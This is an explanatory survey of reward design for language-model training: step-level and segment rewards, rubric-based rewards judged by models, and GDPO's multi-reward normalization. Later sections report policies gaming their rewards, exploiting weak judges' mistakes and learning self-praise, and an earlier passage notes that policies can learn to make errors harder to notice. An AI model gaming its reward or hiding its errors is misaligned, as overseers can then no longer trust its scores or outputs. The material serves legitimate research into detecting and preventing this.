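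The difference in overall quality was smaller, with 30.5% of answers better, 24.5% worse and the rest tied. On 200 answers that would be 61 better and 49 worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The preference-trained policy also had a weak reward model, which ordered only 57.2% of pairs correctly. So the experiment shows that six minutes of marking errors was more useful than six minutes of comparing answers, at least for this task and a model this small. It doesn't separate the benefit of locating errors from the benefit of asking narrower questions.

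### What the weights change

Because each kind of error has its own reward, a developer can change the balance without collecting new labels. Wu and colleagues kept the weights for facts and completeness fixed and varied the weight for relevance:

| Relevance weight | Clauses without irrelevance or repetition | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
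| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |

Some of this follows from the formula, which adds up rewards and so can favor longer answers. A true but irrelevant sentence without a comma gets 0.5 for being true and loses the relevance weight, for a net reward of 0.1 with the highest weight and 0.3 with the lowest. A sentence with two irrelevant clauses loses the weight twice, for a net reward of −0.3 with the highest weight and 0.1 with the lowest. Lowering the weight thus rewards the policy for copying true sentences from the passages even when they are irrelevant.

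Removing a reward model altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance reward, answers became about 75% longer and copied heavily from the passages. Without the fact reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up. The weights therefore have to be chosen carefully, and they are hard to interpret when the rewards vary by different amounts. Later methods address this problem by normalizing each reward separately.

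### Checking every step of a solution

Mathematics suits this kind of feedback because a solution divides into steps, each of which is usually right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues compared a process reward model, which scores every step, with an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is correct. They fine-tuned both from a version of GPT-4 that had not undergone RLHF.

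People labeled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a valid step that did little to solve the problem. Labelers usually stopped at the first negative step. This kept the work close to that of judging a whole solution, because without a known final answer, a person has to find a mistake anyway to be sure that a solution is wrong. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

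When choosing these solutions, the researchers preferred ones that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current reward model, because the model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In simulations with smaller models, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as under random selection.

To compare solutions, the process reward model scores each one by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps are correct. A solution with ten steps at 0.98 each scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08. A solution with twenty steps at 0.98 scores only 0.67, so the method slightly penalizes longer solutions.

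Lightman and colleagues tested the models with best-of-N sampling on 500 competition problems from MATH. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the process reward model picked one with the correct final answer 78.2% of the time. Its lead grew with more solutions to choose from. The outcome reward model did only slightly better than taking the most common final answer. On 234 problems from recent exams, with 100 solutions each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

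However, the outcome model learned from about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the process model learned from solutions chosen for being deceptive. For a fairer test, the team trained small models on identical solutions and used the large process reward model in place of human labelers. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. This was partly because checking only final answers rewards solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning. When the large model marked such solutions as wrong, the outcome model improved but still did worse than the model trained on step labels.

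Uesato and colleagues (2022) found that step feedback and outcome feedback led to similar final accuracy on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies' results to scale, since in their experiments a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback. They used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. The process reward model still made mistakes. It accepted a solution to a probability problem that counted five ways for two people to exchange balls of the same color when there were ten, and so got 1/6 instead of 1/3.

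### Step-level rewards in 2025 and 2026

Both 2023 studies relied on people to find the errors. Researchers now also get step labels from automated judges and from rollouts, according to *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026). In the rollout method, which *Athena* (2025) describes, a model completes the solution several times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the step gets a score of 0.75. This method needs only the correct final answer, but the score doesn't establish whether the step is right, because a strong model may recover from a mistake and a weak one may fail after a good step.

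*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that rollout labels produced worse process reward models than labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. The researchers then kept only the examples where rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of 860,000. Training on these worked about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. These differences showed up when the models had to locate errors, but best-of-N results barely changed, so a reward model can evidently be good at picking correct final answers without being good at finding mistakes.

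Another approach, PRIME, avoids the need for step labels by deriving step rewards from outcome labels. It also keeps updating the reward model on the policy's own solutions, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains. The same survey lists process rewards for other fields and for problems with images. In medicine, *FaithMed* (2026) has a judge score each search or answer step against written criteria, such as whether the step is faithful to the evidence. A step then gets a positive advantage for scoring better than other steps taken in a similar situation.

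The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a policy trained on step rewards may learn to write steps that merely look plausible. It gives the logarithm of a step's estimated probability of being correct as one possible reward. A step with a probability of 0.98 then gets a reward of about −0.02, and a step with a probability of 0.1 gets about −2.3. The policy can raise this reward by reasoning better, but also by making its errors harder to notice.

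*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection. When a program checks the final answer, there is no learned reward model to exploit, but adding a process reward model introduces one that can be exploited at every step. The paper proposes checking steps with programs too, which works only where someone can state formally what a valid step looks like. Judging steps is harder still for agents that take actions such as searching the web, because it often isn't clear until much later whether an action was right.

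Some attempts to use process rewards have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) divided reasoning into steps in several ways and tried rewards from a language model judge, from fixed rules and from the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful training signal with any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Plausible rewards for linear algebra also looked quite different from those for logic. So the case for process rewards is strong for selecting and checking mathematical solutions, but considerably weaker as a general way to train policies.

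### Learning segment rewards from whole-answer preferences

The main objection to human step labels is still their cost. *SCAN* (2025) calls them highly costly for reasoning tasks and notes that the cheaper rollout labels contain considerable noise. Wu and colleagues kept the time per question low, but they had to define the errors for one task and find people who could mark them reliably. In ordinary conversation, it is often unclear what would make a single phrase right or wrong, even when people can easily say which of two answers they prefer.

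In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that existing preference labels may be enough to learn rewards for parts of an answer. Their reward model scores short segments of an answer but learns only from people's choices between whole answers. Nath and colleagues also get a signal for partial answers without labeling them, but they take it from the model's representations.

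The first step is to divide the text. Tokens are awkward units because many are fragments such as "cod" or "neo", and a reward model that reads from left to right has to score them before seeing the rest of the word. Yin and colleagues instead start a new segment wherever the next token is hard to predict. They measure this by the entropy of the language model's prediction:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

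where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. After "Siddhartha", the name "Gautama" is easy to predict, so it stays in the same segment. At the start of a new idea, many continuations are possible and the entropy rises. The researchers set the cutoff at 1.75. With natural logarithms, that is about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens. Cutoffs between 1.75 and 2.25 gave segments of 10 to 22 tokens on average and worked well, while a cutoff of 1.5 gave shorter segments and a weaker policy.

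The reward model then gives each segment a score, and the average becomes the score of the whole answer:

e(x, y) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

where T is the number of segments. Training applies the Bradley–Terry loss to these averages. If the segments of the preferred answer score 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8 and those of the rejected answer 0.5 and −0.1, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2.

With this loss, a single pair doesn't show which segment made the answer better. Segment scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8 would give the same loss as 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The reward model can learn which segments should score higher only from many pairs, where some kinds of phrase keep appearing in preferred answers and others in rejected ones.

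Two adjustments prepare the scores for PPO. Segments near the start of an answer tend to score differently from those near the end, so the researchers estimate the typical mean and spread at each relative position p, where p = 1 is the end of the answer. They fit two simple formulas:

Mean(p) = a · log p + b and Spread(p) = c · log p + d

Each segment's reward is normalized by subtracting the mean for its position and dividing by the spread. The result is split equally among the segment's tokens, so a normalized reward of 0.6 on a three-token segment becomes 0.2 per token.

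The first adjustment matters because policy training maximizes the sum of the segment rewards, whereas the reward model learned from their average. If typical segments had positive scores, the policy could increase its total reward just by writing more segments. Subtracting the mean removes much of that incentive. Without any normalization, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, and its answers got longer.

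In the main experiment, Yin and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with rewards for text of different lengths. GPT-4o or a similar model judged the answers.

| Text receiving each reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena Hard | MT-Bench | Characters per AlpacaEval answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before PPO | 18.9% | 25.1% | 7.33 | 1,473 |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% | 7.46 | 2,164 |
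| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% | 7.51 | 2,626 |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 | 2,257 |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% | 7.58 | 1,940 |

Segment rewards did best on all three benchmarks without making answers much longer than whole-answer rewards did. More frequent rewards didn't always help, since token rewards did worse than whole-answer rewards on Arena Hard. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the Arena Hard scores were 30.4% for segment rewards, 26.0% for token rewards and 18.7% for whole-answer rewards, though the MT-Bench scores were almost identical. Giving a segment's whole reward to its last token raised Phi-3-mini's Arena Hard score to 39.1%, but lowered its AlpacaEval score to 26.0% and produced longer answers.

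Two further tests help explain the gain. When the researchers used the segment reward model to give only one score per answer, the policy did about as well as with an ordinary reward model (27.2% on AlpacaEval). The improvement therefore came from delivering the reward in parts, not from better scoring of whole answers. When they used an ordinary reward model to score segments, the policy got worse than before training, at 14.4%. That makes sense because ordinary training ignores the scores at every token but the last. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) reports a related weakness: ordinary reward models given only the first half of each answer chose the better one 48% to 60% of the time. The paper's temporally coherent reward models address this with extra loss terms.

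Yin and colleagues tested only conversation and instruction following, and they did not compare their segment rewards with human judgments of the same segments. A reward can make training easier without identifying the exact mistake, and whole-answer labels seem much worse than step labels for locating mistakes. On ProcessBench, which tests whether models can find errors in mathematical solutions, Nikulkov reports an average score of 78.3 for a model trained on step labels and 44.9 for the best model trained only on outcomes. The first model has 72 billion parameters and the second has 8 billion, so the difference in scores is only partly due to the labels.

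## Rewards stated in words: prompts, feedback and rubrics

People can often explain what they want more easily than they can label thousands of examples of it. Developers can ask a language model to judge answers against such an explanation and use its judgments as the reward. GRAM's judgments also come from a language model, but that model was trained on preference labels. In this section's methods, people supply a description, a critique or a list of criteria instead.

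### A prompt in place of a reward model

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to judge small game-playing agents. The prompt had four parts: a description of the game, the user's goal, what the agent had just done, and a question about whether this met the goal. A short program turned GPT-3's answer into 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the agent learned from that number.

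The researchers tried three kinds of game:

- In the **Ultimatum Game**, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, both get nothing. The agent had to reject the splits that a particular user would reject, such as any that gave the user less than 30%. The prompt contained ten examples, or one example with an explanation.
- In four **matrix games**, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose their moves at the same time. The goal was a well-known idea such as equal payoffs or the highest total payoff, and the prompt gave no examples.
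- In **DealOrNoDeal**, two players negotiate over books, hats and balls. The goal was a style, such as stubborn or competitive, and the prompt showed three example negotiations with explanations.

For the first and third games, the researchers compared GPT-3 with a small reward model trained on the same few examples. For the matrix games, they compared it with GPT-3 prompted without the goal. The arrows below run from the comparison method to the full method.

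| Game | Correct rewards | Accuracy of the trained agent | Agent trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum Game | 67% → 91% | 67% → 90% | 100% |
| Matrix games | 19% → 61% | 54% → 88% | 100% |
| DealOrNoDeal | 50% → 90% | 33% → 80% | 84% |

The comparison favors GPT-3 because reward models are normally trained on many more than three examples. The more informative result is that the small reward model needed hundreds more labeled negotiations to match GPT-3. The explanations also helped a lot. When GPT-3 was given a single Ultimatum Game example, removing the explanation lowered its accuracy by about 32%.

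In a pilot study, ten people each chose a negotiating style and explained whether three examples showed it. They rated the resulting agent 3.7 out of 5 for matching their style and rated an agent trained on the opposite labels 1.6. An agent with no particular style would have been a harder comparison. GPT-3 may also have memorized some of the matrix games, since its accuracy fell for most goals when the researchers shuffled the payoffs.

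### What feedback in words adds to a number

Kwon's agents never saw the users' explanations. GPT-3 read them and passed on a one or a zero. Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023), in *LLF-Bench*, built a set of tests for agents that read the feedback themselves. It has five kinds of feedback. One of the tasks is to write poems with a fixed number of syllables per line, so suppose an agent writes a haiku with 5, 8 and 5 syllables, where the second line should have 7. The feedback could be:

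| Kind of feedback | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The reward in words | "Your score is 0." |
| What was good | "The first line has the right length." |
| What was bad | "The second line has eight syllables." |
| What to do next | "Cut one syllable from the second line." |
| What to avoid next | "Don't make the third line any longer." |

With only the score, the agent would have to change one thing after another until the score improved. The other kinds of feedback show where the problem is or how to fix it. Similarly, in a navigation task with four doors, learning that one door was wrong leaves three to try, while a suggestion can identify the right one.

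LLF-Bench has eight groups of tasks, including movie recommendations, parking a car and controlling a robot arm. The agent doesn't see the numerical reward, which researchers use only to measure its performance. Each message to the agent has several paraphrases, so it can't succeed just by adapting to one wording.

Programs write all the feedback, and in some tasks they use a known solution. This makes the feedback accurate and easy to produce, but it leaves out the main difficulty with chatbots, which is finding someone who knows how to improve the answer. PPO and GRPO also need a numerical reward, so most language-model training uses words to help a judge produce a better number.

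### Scoring an answer with a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, did this with a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts. Paying experts to write that many rubrics would have cost a lot, so GPT-4o wrote the medical ones and o3-mini the scientific ones, guided by reference answers. The models had to write criteria that a judge could check one at a time, and to label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Pitfalls describe likely mistakes, phrased so that an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

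The researchers combined the criteria in two ways. In explicit scoring, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table shortens the rubric to four criteria and applies it to two invented answers. Answer A recommends 150 units with little explanation. Answer B discusses the risks well but recommends all 780.

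| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends about 150 units in the first four hours | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Explains why doctors start with a partial dose | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Notes that the patient's condition is severe | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Warns against correcting the acidity too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 1.3 / 2.9 = 0.45 | 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66 |

B gets the higher reward despite recommending five times the safe dose. If these were the only two answers in a GRPO group, training would make B more likely and A less likely. Raising the first weight to 3 would fix this case by changing the rewards to 0.67 for A and 0.39 for B, but a developer can't check 20,000 rubrics for such problems by hand.

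In implicit scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the answer one grade from 1 to 10. A good judge can recognize that a dangerous dose outweighs everything else, but developers can't see exactly how it weighed the criteria. Both methods give the policy a single number, while GDPO, a later method, keeps the rewards separate for longer.

### How much the rubrics helped

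Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit scoring did best overall. Compared with asking the judge for a grade without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and of 7% on the science questions in GPQA. HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4o-mini applied them here too, so the test closely resembles the training. The GPQA gain is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers.

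In another experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grade without a rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Grade from comparing with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |
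| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the judge either a reference or a rubric added about 8 points, and giving it a rubric written from the reference added 12. So a rubric helps beyond what the reference answer provides, but the two overlap a good deal. Model-written rubrics also worked about as well as the physicians' own, which is encouraging.

The weights seem to matter less than the bicarbonate example might suggest. Removing the importance labels gave a score of 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%. A single general rubric for all prompts also worked less well than a separate rubric for each.

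Rubrics can help even when a program can check the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize unsound steps in mathematical solutions.

### Training a judge on an expert's critiques

Gunjal's rubrics stay fixed during training, though nobody knows in advance how the policy will learn to satisfy them. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) collect new critiques as the policy changes. Their method is meant for tasks where a few experts can judge outputs well but can't judge a hundred thousand of them.

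They tested it on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned the first experiment for AI alignment research projects. Models stood in for human experts, with Claude Opus 4.1 judging the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 judging the research plans. For each sample, the expert model wrote a detailed critique and gave a score from 0 to 100.

The policy itself learned from a weaker judge, built from the same model as the policy. The researchers trained the policy against this judge for a while, collected expert critiques of its latest answers, updated the judge and continued. They updated the judge in one of two ways:

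- **By prompting.** The expert model read ten graded samples and wrote a rubric for the weaker judge. The researchers made 10 or 20 such prompts and averaged the scores from the three that agreed best with the expert. They also tried putting graded examples straight into the prompt.
- **By fine-tuning.** The weaker judge learned to write the expert's critiques and scores itself.

They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

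share = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Training directly on around 100,000 expert scores gave the best results, raising story scores by 39 points and research plan scores by 18. For stories, 80% of the improvement is therefore about 31 points.

| Judge | Stories | Research plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert's instructions, no updates | 8% | 39% |
| Updated by prompting | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | Up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
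| Updated by fine-tuning | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the prompt helped with stories but not with research plans, where Haiku was already a fairly good judge. Fine-tuning worked much better on both. But even the smallest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 critiques, which would be a lot of work for a few human experts.

The critiques seem to have mattered more than the scores. When Ye and Benton trained a judge on scores alone, with as much data as in their largest run on stories, the policy began to overoptimize within 200 steps after every update. A judge trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. However, the score-only judge also had to give a score without first writing out its reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

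The researchers also derived a rough test of whether a judge will help:

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (expert score × judge's advantage)

Here η is the size of the training step. Suppose the expert gives two stories 70 and 50, and the judge gives them advantages of +1 and −1. The average product is (70 − 50) / 2 = 10, so training should improve the stories. If the judge ranked them the other way around, the result would be −10. In practice, the formula often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling. Ye and Benton suggest that problems such as incoherence or excessive length can make quality collapse suddenly, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture.

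Each method was run only once or twice, and the same expert models gave the feedback and judged the results. The experiments therefore show that a weaker model can learn a stronger model's taste from the stronger model's critiques, but human experts may be less consistent or harder to imitate.

### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

A rubric gives unreliable rewards if the judge applying it makes mistakes. To test how much the choice of judge matters, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini, the judge Gunjal and colleagues had used, and with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. They checked both judges' decisions against a panel of three leading models. On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed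 on 92% of both.

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising after the panel's scores had leveled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

The undeserved credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, a criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the answer only implied. In the rest, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of what the criterion required. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about one-seventh as often. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would probably prevent some of the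 mistakes in the first group.

Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics helped judges of every size recognize the better of two medical answers, and helped the smallest judges most. But a weak judge that improves on ordinary answers with a rubric may still make enough mistakes for a policy to exploit during training.

A stronger judge can't make up for what a rubric omits. Even after training with the stronger judge, models grading without the rubric preferred the original policy, although those using it preferred the trained one. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that criteria asking for particular content encourage long answers full of claims. Model judges usually favor longer answers, so a simple bias can't easily explain why those without the rubric preferred the original policy.

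### Biases that survive a checklist

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reviews evidence that an answer's position, length and sentiment sway model judges, and that judges favor their own writing. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges favor their own answers even on narrow yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. A judge could be over 50% more likely to wrongly pass an answer that failed such a criterion if it had written the answer itself. On HealthBench, this bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points. It is a particular concern for methods like Ye and Benton's, where the policy and its judge start as the same model.

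The bias shrank with several judges but did not disappear. Using several judges also can't remove a bias that they all share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated with its length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately added such a bias in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* to see how a policy finds it. They trained Qwen3-4B on two datasets and gave it a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, and did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting favored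 words at about step 116 but self-praise only at about step 478.

On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Other tests can fail to detect such damage. After instruction-following training, the policy scored 10.5 on Arena Hard with the self-praise bonus and 8.5 without it, though the policy trained with the bonus had become worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena Hard's AI judge favors some of the same features. Since they chose the bonus themselves, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary judges cause this much harm.

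Researchers have proposed several defenses. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the policy can't keep optimizing against the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to decide when to stop training. They show the policy the rubric, have it write ten answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking roughly when the panel's scores peaked, while the training reward was still rising. The check doesn't require a stronger judge, but it can't reveal an important quality missing from the rubric.

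## GDPO and its successors: several rewards in one policy update

Developers increasingly train for several things at once, such as correctness, brevity and the right format, each with its own reward. A policy update can only make an answer more or less likely, so developers have to combine these rewards into one number per answer. Two earlier systems, Sparrow and ArmoRM, combined them into a single reward before the update. GDPO and the methods that followed it combine them while computing the update.

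### Sparrow's rules and ArmoRM's gate

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow with two kinds of reward model. One was a standard preference model, trained on people's choices between answers. The other, a rule model, took a conversation and one of 23 written rules, such as not to make threats, and estimated whether Sparrow had broken the rule. To collect training data for the rule model, the researchers asked people to trick Sparrow into breaking a particular rule and to judge whether it had. The policy's reward included both models' scores.

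Separate models let people answer narrower questions, but adding up the scores still imposes a trade-off. Suppose the total is the preference score minus λ times the probability of a rule violation. Answer A has a preference score of 1.5 and a 40% chance of breaking a rule, while B has a score of 0.9 and a 10% chance. A has the higher total if λ is below 2, and B does if λ is above 2. A fixed λ weighs safety against appeal the same way in every conversation, though people may want to be much stricter in some than in others.

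ArmoRM, an open reward model from 2024, lets the weights depend on the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues gave it 19 outputs, each trained on ratings of one attribute, such as truthfulness, safety or the readability of code. A small additional network, the gate, reads only the prompt and produces 19 positive weights that add up to one. The score is

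r(x, y) = g₁(x) · r₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r₁₉(x, y)

where g₁ to g₁₉ are the weights and r₁ to r₁₉ the attribute scores. The researchers trained the gate on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss and kept the rest of the model fixed. It can learn to weigh safety heavily when someone asks about explosives and readability when someone asks for a program. Since the gate never sees the answer, the policy can't shift the weights by writing differently. But for any one prompt the weights are still fixed, and they reflect the typical choices of whoever labeled the pairs.

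### When different rewards give the same advantage

Even with sensible weights, information can get lost between the reward and the policy update. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and calculates how much better each is than the group's average. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first. If R_j is the total for answer j, its advantage is

A_j = (R_j − mean of the group's totals) / standard deviation of the group's totals

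A positive advantage makes the answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *GDPO*, a January 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, showed that this formula can give the same advantages to quite different results.

Their example has two answers and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. Say that one reward is for correctness and the other for format. In one group, the first answer receives neither reward and the second receives only the format reward, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. In another group, the first answer again receives neither reward but the second receives both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The mean and standard deviation are now both 1, and the advantages are again −1 and +1. The policy update therefore reinforces an answer that is only well formatted as strongly as one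 that is also correct.

GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds up the results:

A_kj = (r_kj − mean of reward k in the group) / standard deviation of reward k in the group

S_j = A_1j + A_2j + … + A_nj

where r_kj is reward k for answer j. If both answers get the same value for a reward, that reward contributes zero.

| Rewards of the two answers | Totals | GRPO advantages | Sum of separately normalized rewards |
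| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither reward; format only | 0, 1 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| Neither reward; both rewards | 0, 2 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |

The paper gives 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because it uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, but the ratio is the same. As the number of answers or rewards increases, the number of cases that GDPO can distinguish grows much faster than it does for GRPO.

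With more rewards, the sums also get larger, which would make the updates larger. GDPO therefore normalizes a second time, over all answers to all prompts in the training batch:

final advantage = (S_j − batch mean) / batch standard deviation

If a batch contained only the two groups in the table, its standard deviation would be about 1.58, and the final advantages would be ±0.63 in the first group and ±1.26 in the second. The second group would still have twice the effect of the first. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, some runs failed to converge.

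Removing the division by the standard deviation from GRPO would also give the two groups different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. Some developers already use GRPO in this form for other reasons. In GDPO's tool-calling experiment, however, the policy trained this way learned to call tools about as well as with ordinary GRPO, but none of its answers had the right format. A likely reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so without the division, groups whose answers differed only in format had little influence compared with those whose answers differed in correctness.

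### One reward dominating through scale

Differences in scale between rewards matter for ordinary GRPO too. Suppose one reward typically varies by 1 within a group and another by 0.1. Even if the developer gives both a weight of one, the first counts about ten times as much in the total, and dividing the total by a single number afterward doesn't change that.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured this effect in a setting without correct answers to check against. They rewarded the policy for agreement, meaning the share of seven sampled solutions that reached the same final answer, and for self-certainty, a measure of how confidently the policy predicted each token. Agreement runs from 0 to 1, while the scale of self-certainty depends on vocabulary size.

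The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems twice, with the same settings except for the order in which they added and normalized the rewards. When they added first, the gradient from the self-certainty reward was 10 to 20 times as large as the one from the agreement reward. When they normalized first, the two were similar in size. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, peaked at 69.4% with addition first and 73.0% with normalization first. By step 280, it had fallen to 46.5% in the first run and 67.2% in the second. This is good evidence that a difference in scale alone can let one reward dominate training and make the policy less accurate.

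Normalization can't improve the rewards themselves. Both rewards favor answers the model is already confident about, so a policy can increase them without reasoning any better. The good result above also depended on a penalty that Joarder and colleagues applied to the 2% of tokens most responsible for making the policy overconfident. Without the penalty, GSM8K accuracy reached 73.2% and then fell to 1.1% by step 340, even with separate normalization. A 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy fell much less, from 83.6% to 80.4%.

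### GDPO on tools, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5 models learned from 4,000 examples to choose a software tool and fill in its parameters. On a public test of tool use, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It gave answers in the right format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For the 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO beat GRPO by 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

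For mathematics, they trained three models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows averages over five benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over the limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7%, 51.8%, 55.0% | 63.1%, 4.0%, 2.4% |
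| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0%, 68.3%, 68.9% | 54.2%, 0.9%, 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8%, 70.6%, 70.9% | 33.4%, 1.2%, 0.3% |

GDPO kept answers within the length limit more often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. The accuracy gain is clear for the smallest model and slight for the other two, so the paper's statement that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is a bit strong. The length limit also reduced accuracy on AIME, the hardest of the five benchmarks. All three models were less accurate there after GDPO than before training, and Qwen3-4B dropped from 63.7% to 56.9%.

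A later comparison suggests that GDPO's advantage in accuracy depends on how long training lasts. In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained the same three models with the same two rewards and tested them after 50 steps. GRPO was more accurate on all three, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, though GDPO again kept more answers within the limit. In the original experiment with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps while GDPO's kept rising. GDPO may therefore help accuracy mostly by keeping long training runs stable.

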